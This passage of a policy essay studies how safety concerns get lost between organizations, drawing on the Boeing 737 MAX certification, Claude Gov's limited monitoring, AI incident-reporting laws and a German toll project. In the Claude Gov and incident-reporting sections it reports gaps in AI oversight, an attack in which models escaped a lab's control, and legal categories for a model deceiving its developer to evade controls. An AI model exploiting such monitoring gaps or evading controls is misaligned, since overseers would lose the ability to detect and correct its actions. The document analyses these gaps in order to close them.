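Uber's test program had almost no outside review, whereas Boeing dealt with a regulator with decades of experience. The two crashes of the 737 MAX, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. The software used readings from only one of the plane's two sensors, and most pilots did not know it existed.

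The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces much of the trouble to delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. These engineers know the product better than any official, which is a good reason to delegate, and regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

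Boeing's authorized representatives owed a duty to the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The authorized representatives gave the FAA incomplete information. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering planes without a working alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagree, and did not tell the FAA.

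Boeing's choice of words also influenced what the FAA would review. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Since the FAA wanted to review novel designs itself, the description helped move MCAS out of the FAA's review.

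In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the plane's tail surface further at low speeds. The company did not reassess the program after this change or analyze what would happen if one or more parts failed. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who made that decision did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash, so they had based it on the earlier, less powerful version of MCAS. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

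The FAA relied on Boeing's judgment, and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, signed for a central part of it. He approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the committee that he had relied on the advice of the program's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised.

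Several people nevertheless came close to identifying the problem. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that the pilot could fight the program and over time end up with the plane badly out of trim. This closely resembles what happened in both crashes. The colleague understood the mechanism but put the concern in a category that did not lead to action.

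The committee's conclusions are severe and its staff belonged to one party, but other investigators support parts of its account. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing's delegation process did not make the company's representatives independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Staff for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee drew on whistleblowers' accounts and concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the regulator was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

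The inspector general's most troubling finding is that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an existing aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought that after many safe years, people had begun to equate compliance with safety. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA had come to trust its process much as an operator comes to trust a car that seldom fails.

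### Monitoring the classified version of Claude

Anthropic's approval of military use depends on a condition the company cannot check. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security work. In its ruling on the company's dispute with the department, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared Claude Gov's safeguards with those of the commercial version.

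Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and sets a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is a "purely contractual limit", which the company has no technical means of enforcing, and it cannot directly see how the department uses the model. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which the contract prohibited, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only if someone had told the company or the press.

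The department has a sound reason to keep classified prompts from a private company, and the arrangement is not evidence that anyone broke the rules. The risk scores could still protect people if someone in the department reads them, knows which scores are worrying and has the authority to act. But Anthropic's researchers, who know most about how the model fails, cannot help interpret them. This lack of information may matter more for the safety of everyday use than the question that largely occupied the litigation, which was whether Anthropic might have too much control over Claude.

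The government's security approvals do not fill this gap, because they covered only the protection of secrets and data. In August 2025 the company and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. If a court or congressional office took the earlier approvals as proof that the model suited its work, it would be relying on evidence about security from a different setting.

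### Forty hazards and 52 reviews

A project can have many reviews and still miss hazards. Suppose the people involved in a benefits office's AI project know of 40 hazards between them, but nobody has listed them all in one place. The lab reviews 24 of them and the agency reviews 18. Nine of these are on both lists, so neither reviews the remaining seven.

| Who reviews the hazard | Number of hazards |
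|---|---|
| The lab only | 15 |
| The agency only | 9 |
| Both | 9 |
| Neither | 7 |

An auditor then reviews 10 hazards, all of them among the lab's 24. The project has now had 24 + 18 + 10 = 52 reviews, an average of 1.3 per hazard, yet 7 hazards have had none. The auditor's repeat reviews may still be valuable, because a second opinion on a catastrophic risk can be worth more than a first opinion on a minor one. But if the auditor had chosen from the 16 hazards that the lab left out, it could have covered all 7 missing ones with three reviews left over.

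Now suppose that 4 of the lab's approvals depend on monitoring by the agency. The lab might accept that summaries will occasionally omit a fact because it assumes the agency will compare a sample of them with the full files. All 4 hazards are among the 15 that the lab reviews but the agency does not, so the agency's reviewers never consider them and nobody sets up the monitoring. If the auditor looked at any of the 4, it made the same assumption. Without the monitoring, these hazards are uncovered too, which raises the number of uncovered hazards from 7 to 11, more than a quarter of the total.

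The 4 may be more dangerous than the 7 because the records show that someone approved them. An official who compared the lists would soon find the 7 gaps. To find the 4, the official would have to read the lab's reasoning, notice the assumption and ask the agency whether it was true.

### Ordinary coordination failures?

Division of labor could explain these losses without institutional logics. When several organizations divide a job, some information is lost at each handover, whatever the people involved believe about legitimate goals or evidence.

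The Lion Air crash supports the skeptic's case. The day before the crash, the same plane had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit by chance, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the cutoff switches, so the next crew lacked information that could have saved them. Both crews flew for the same airline, had the same kind of training and wanted to stay alive, so a conflict of logics cannot explain the omission.

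Other evidence also suggests that safety concerns can be lost without a conflict between institutional logics. The FAA's own offices communicated poorly with one another about MCAS, and the Department of Transportation OIG blamed communication gaps and incomplete guidance for part of the failure. The missed hazards in the invented example could also have occurred without a conflict. If the lab had picked 24 of the 40 hazards at random and the agency 18, together they would have missed about 9 on average, which is more than the 7 they did miss.

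Self-interest explains much of the loss of safety concerns that coordination problems do not. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training for pilots, which is enough to explain why employees avoided calling MCAS new. A company can understand what its regulator would consider a risk and still hide the problem.

The idea of conflicting logics is more useful for cases where people received information and didn't act on it. The Boeing engineer who asked about repeated activation got an answer from someone who understood the question. FAA managers heard their own technical experts' objections about the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables and overruled them. Ocasio's account of attention, in which people act on a fact once they see it as relevant to their role, fits such decisions much better than a failure to communicate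 does.

The clearest clash was at the factory that built the 737 MAX. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, warned the plant's general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop production over problems like these. He testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." If Pierson remembered correctly, the manager rejected the standard as one for another kind of organization, without disputing the facts. This is only one side's recollection, however, and a manager who cared only about money might have said the same. Pierson's concerns were also about production, not MCAS, so acting on them might not have prevented the crashes.

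If conflicting logics cause safety concerns to be lost, projects should lose the same kind of concern repeatedly, even after the staff change, whereas poor coordination should lose all sorts of concerns, mostly at the worst handovers. In AI projects, the concerns most likely to be lost are about harms that are hard to measure before release and fall on people who are not party to the contract, such as applicants for benefits. Labs tend to leave these harms out of their release rules, and auditors often start from the labs' claims. Researchers could compare the hazards missed across many projects to see whether they resemble one another more than chance would predict.

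A quicker test would be to show all the parties the 7 missing hazards. They would divide up the work at their next meeting if the problem was coordination, but if their logics conflicted, each would explain why the hazards were not really safety problems, or not its own. The aftermath of the Tempe crash is suggestive but ambiguous. Uber changed its procedures within nine months. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, but 20 months after the crash it still let other companies test in the same way. It had also created an institute to advance the technology in that time. The state no longer lacked information. It may have seen innovation as part of its public duty, or it may simply have wanted the companies' business.

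Coordination failures and self-interest therefore account for most of what went wrong in these two cases, and conflicting logics for a smaller part. The cause still affects which remedies would work. With a better logbook form, the second Lion Air crew might have learned about the cutoff switches, but the Boeing engineer would have received the same answer.

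## Arrangements that connect the separate safety judgments

Uber's managers could have learned from their own videos that operators were not watching the road, but nobody had the job of finding out. Organizations that share an AI project can close many such gaps without agreeing on what "safe" means. They have to write down what each approval assumes, make someone responsible for checking those assumptions, and get bad news to a person who can act on it. Any such arrangement can also become mere paperwork over time.

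### Safety cases with named owners

The writers of a safety case divide their main claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting, into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. A safety case is most useful when an approval rests on a condition nobody checks, or when people rely on evidence from a different setting. To work between organizations, it needs an owner for every assumption and a condition that ends the approval. Part of a case for a benefits office's summary tool might look like this invented example:

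| Claim | Evidence | Owner | The approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely leaves out a fact that affects eligibility | Tests on 500 past applications | The lab's evaluation lead | The lab changes the model |
| Caseworkers read the full file before refusing anyone | Records of which files they opened | The head of the benefits office | They open fewer than 95 percent of these files |
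| The lab hears about serious omissions | A monthly error report | The agency's contract manager | A report is more than two weeks late |

The lab can supply evidence for the first claim, but only the office can find out whether the second is true. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, whose findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when any of those conditions fails. Under such a rule, Boeing's redesign of MCAS would have cancelled the earlier assessment, provided Boeing had told the regulator about it.

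Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Other things changed on the platforms too, so it is hard to say how much the safety cases helped. The evidence of how they fail is clearer. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the contractor BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards in the plane's safety case open without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without reading the reports. Many of those involved assumed the plane was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

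The Nimrod aircraft, like many AI projects, had a developer, a government deployer and an outside reviewer, and all three treated its safety case as a task to finish. Naming an owner for each assumption in the safety case would make it harder to treat it that way, but would not help much if the owner had no time to check the assumption or no authority to ground the plane.

### Contracts that assign monitoring

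A contract can require someone to do the monitoring that a safety case assumes. The agency might agree to compare 100 summaries a month with the full files, and to tell the lab within five days if a summary left out a fact that could change a decision. The lab might agree to reply within 30 days and to warn the agency before changing the model. These clauses would cover the four hazards in the earlier example that the lab approved because it assumed the agency was watching for them.

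The lab should also tell the agency when it finds its own mistakes. A health department that had relied on Astra's original medical scores would have needed to know when OpenAI corrected them. Secrecy makes this kind of notice harder, but it is still possible. The Department of War cannot show Anthropic its classified prompts, but it could tell the company how many received high risk scores and what kinds of failure they revealed.

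The evidence for these clauses comes mainly from accidents in which nobody had such a duty, such as the 737 MAX crashes.

The European Union's AI Act includes a version of this duty. It requires organizations that use a "high-risk" system to monitor it and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to judge eligibility for benefits, but a tool that only performs a preparatory task may be excluded, much as an American tool is excluded if it is not a "principal basis" for a decision. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for such uses to December 2, 2027.

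In the United States, a federal agency's contract may take precedence over state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. A federal agency that wants the developer to hear about failures should therefore write that into the contract.

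Monitoring clauses become a formality when people collect records that nobody reviews, as Uber did with its videos. The parties may also prefer not to know about problems, because an agency that reports many errors may have to stop using a tool it bought at a large discount, and a lab notified of a defect may find it harder to deny responsibility later.

### Incident reports

A contract connects only the parties that sign it, but incident reporting can warn others who use the same model. It also gives people who notice a problem a place to report it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require such reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

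| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office known as DIGIT | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
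| What developers must report | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | Similar to California | Also serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights |

The attack on Hugging Face was the first well-known case of models escaping a lab's control, but California said it did not have to be reported under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This kind might arguably have applied, but it excludes behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity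 breaches looks like a better fit.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in November California's attorney general sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can punish a failure, but it comes too late to warn anyone, and the next developer may not voluntarily disclose an attack.

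A report to the state may also never reach the agencies that use the model. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to other parts of government but does not require them to tell customers. Incident reports are exempt from public records law in California and, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, in New York. There is good reason for confidentiality, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. California will publish an anonymized annual summary, first due on January 1, 2027. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

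Officials also need time and expertise to read what they receive. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

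Aviation has had a broader system for decades. In December 1974, after a misunderstanding over an air traffic control clearance, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA cannot punish anyone. It removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

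The reporting system has limits even in aviation. Because reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is. Nobody has to act on them, either. After the first 737 MAX crash, one pilot complained in a report that the plane's manual was badly inadequate, but the second crash still happened four months later.

An AI version would also have to deal with errors that go unnoticed. A caseworker who trusts a bad summary may never learn of the error, whereas pilots who nearly hit a mountain usually find out. Useful reports would therefore have to come partly from routine checks and applicants' appeals. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the law's definition of such incidents does not cover an applicant wrongly losing benefits.

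### Protection for staff who disagree

Some warnings never become incident reports because the person who could write one fears losing their job. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report that accuses an officer is not shared with that officer.

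These protections are strong but narrow, covering only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments to the bill for restricting who qualifies. A salesperson who hears from a customer that a model is failing would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

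SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the right powers inside the company. It does not list outside auditors, so this part of the law would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researchers for anything they told METR. The law also does not cover employees of the agency or the auditor.

Contracts could fill some of this gap. A lab, an agency and an auditor could each name a person whom staff from the other two may contact, and agree in advance what they may share. Setting up a channel is probably not enough if staff fear the consequences of using it, as some did at Boeing. An internal channel has become a formality when the company reports every month that it is still looking into the matter. Directors could check for this by asking how many reports led to a change and how long that took.

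### Duties to disclose and to admit outsiders

Disclosure laws help most when one party treats another's approval as proof, because they let the party relying on the approval see what the other examined. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any major change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

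Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, which officials then verify. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, because rules written too early could entrench bad practices. But a company can comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved, which leaves officials with little to verify.

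California has taken small steps towards outside assessment. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary category of approved auditors and AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors that starts in 2029, but neither requires labs to have an audit. A court may treat an SB 813 audit as relevant to a company's liability, but not conclusive. This gives companies some reason to commission an audit, and perhaps to look for a lenient auditor.

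In November 2026 the state proposed going further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and power for the state to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The recommendations are not law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

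The EU already requires more. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must tell the companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, which for a large lab is far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

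Self-interest affects which duties companies support. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request could also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors might struggle with the cost. The proposal could still be good, because it covers the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began.

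Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose an independent body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defense. This requirement could connect the auditor to the deployer as well as the lab, but only if the agency buying the model also asked the auditor to examine how the agency uses it.

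### How a German toll project converged

Beck, Gregory and Marschollek (2015) argue in *The Interplay of Institutional Logics in IT Public–Private Partnerships* that the German government and its contractors went beyond sharing information and rescued a failing project by merging their institutional logics. In September 2002 Germany hired TollCollect, a consortium that included Deutsche Telekom and DaimlerChrysler, to build a satellite-based system for charging trucks on its highways. The researchers conducted 12 interviews, four of them on the public side, and collected 2,422 press articles.

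At first the two sides worked separately. Officials kept changing the requirements to match the toll law, but they refused to move the August 31, 2003 deadline because the same law had set it. The companies treated the work as an ordinary IT project and did not report problems clearly. In May 2003 they announced the system was ready. That summer, outside auditors found that it did not meet all the legal requirements.

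The audit led the two sides to negotiate. They agreed on a second delay in October, and the companies replaced TollCollect's top managers. Officials and engineers then wrote requirements together, met weekly and tested the system jointly. The officials learned that engineers could not finish until the requirements stopped changing. The officials also explained which requirements they could not give up, such as treating all truck operators equally.

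Under a plan agreed in February 2004, a reduced system would start in January 2005, and the remaining functions would follow a year later. The companies abandoned their plans for extra commercial services, and the officials stopped insisting on round-the-clock enforcement on every highway. When a federal committee questioned this concession, the officials and the companies calculated that full enforcement would cost too much for the extra revenue it would bring in. The system started on time and came to collect more than €3 billion a year.

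Beck and colleagues see the result as a new, shared logic. But they interviewed people in 2006 and 2007, when the project's success may have made the cooperation look smoother than it had been. Both sides also had strong practical reasons to compromise, since the government had already counted the tolls in its budget and the companies faced penalties.

The two sides learned to run the system together while still in a legal dispute over who should pay for the delay. The government began arbitration in 2004 because of the system's troubled start, according to Transport Topics' *Daimler, Deutsche Telekom Settle Toll-Collection Dispute*. The dispute ended in 2018 with a settlement of around €3.2 billion, which included services the companies had already provided, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Contingent liabilities*.

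### Why the judgments should stay separate

The toll project also provides evidence against convergence. During test runs in mid-2004 the system was still failing, but officials no longer escalated every failure immediately. Beck and colleagues regard this as a sign of trust. They may be right about a toll system, where the worst result is usually lost revenue. But in a system that could injure people, an official used to the contractor's temporary fixes may stop noticing a serious fault. Auditors from outside the partnership were the ones who exposed the project's problems in 2003.

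Reviewers with different logics can catch different errors. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 percent of hazards. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9 percent of the hazards (0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same assumptions and miss the same hazards, both will miss 30 percent. In a project with 40 hazards, they would miss about 4 in the first case and 12 in the second. A single definition of safety could therefore make a project look more thoroughly reviewed while leaving more hazards undiscovered. If everyone adopted the labs' definition, no reviewer would list harms to benefits applicants, and if everyone adopted the benefits office's, nobody would test whether the system helps people make biological weapons.

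But separate reviewers can keep their own standards and still maintain one shared list showing each hazard, who examined it, what they assumed and who has to act if the assumption fails. An evaluator who distrusts a lab's idea of acceptable risk can use the list as easily as one who accepts that idea. Such a list would also have revealed the 7 hazards that nobody reviewed and the 4 that depended on monitoring that nobody did.

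Even a shared list of hazards can make the parties' judgments agree more than they should. An auditor who reads the lab's list first may look only for the hazards on it. To avoid this, each party could write its own list before seeing the others'. The parties could then record any disagreements on the combined list instead of settling on one rating.

Shared records work best when the parties would act on a concern once they knew about it. They would have done little to resolve the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, because the two understood each other's position on autonomous weapons but disagreed about who had the right to decide. A legislature or a court has to settle that kind of dispute. In the benefits office, the parties can settle most of their differences themselves, as long as the person responsible for the assumption that caseworkers read the full file can also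 suspend the tool when caseworkers stop reading it.
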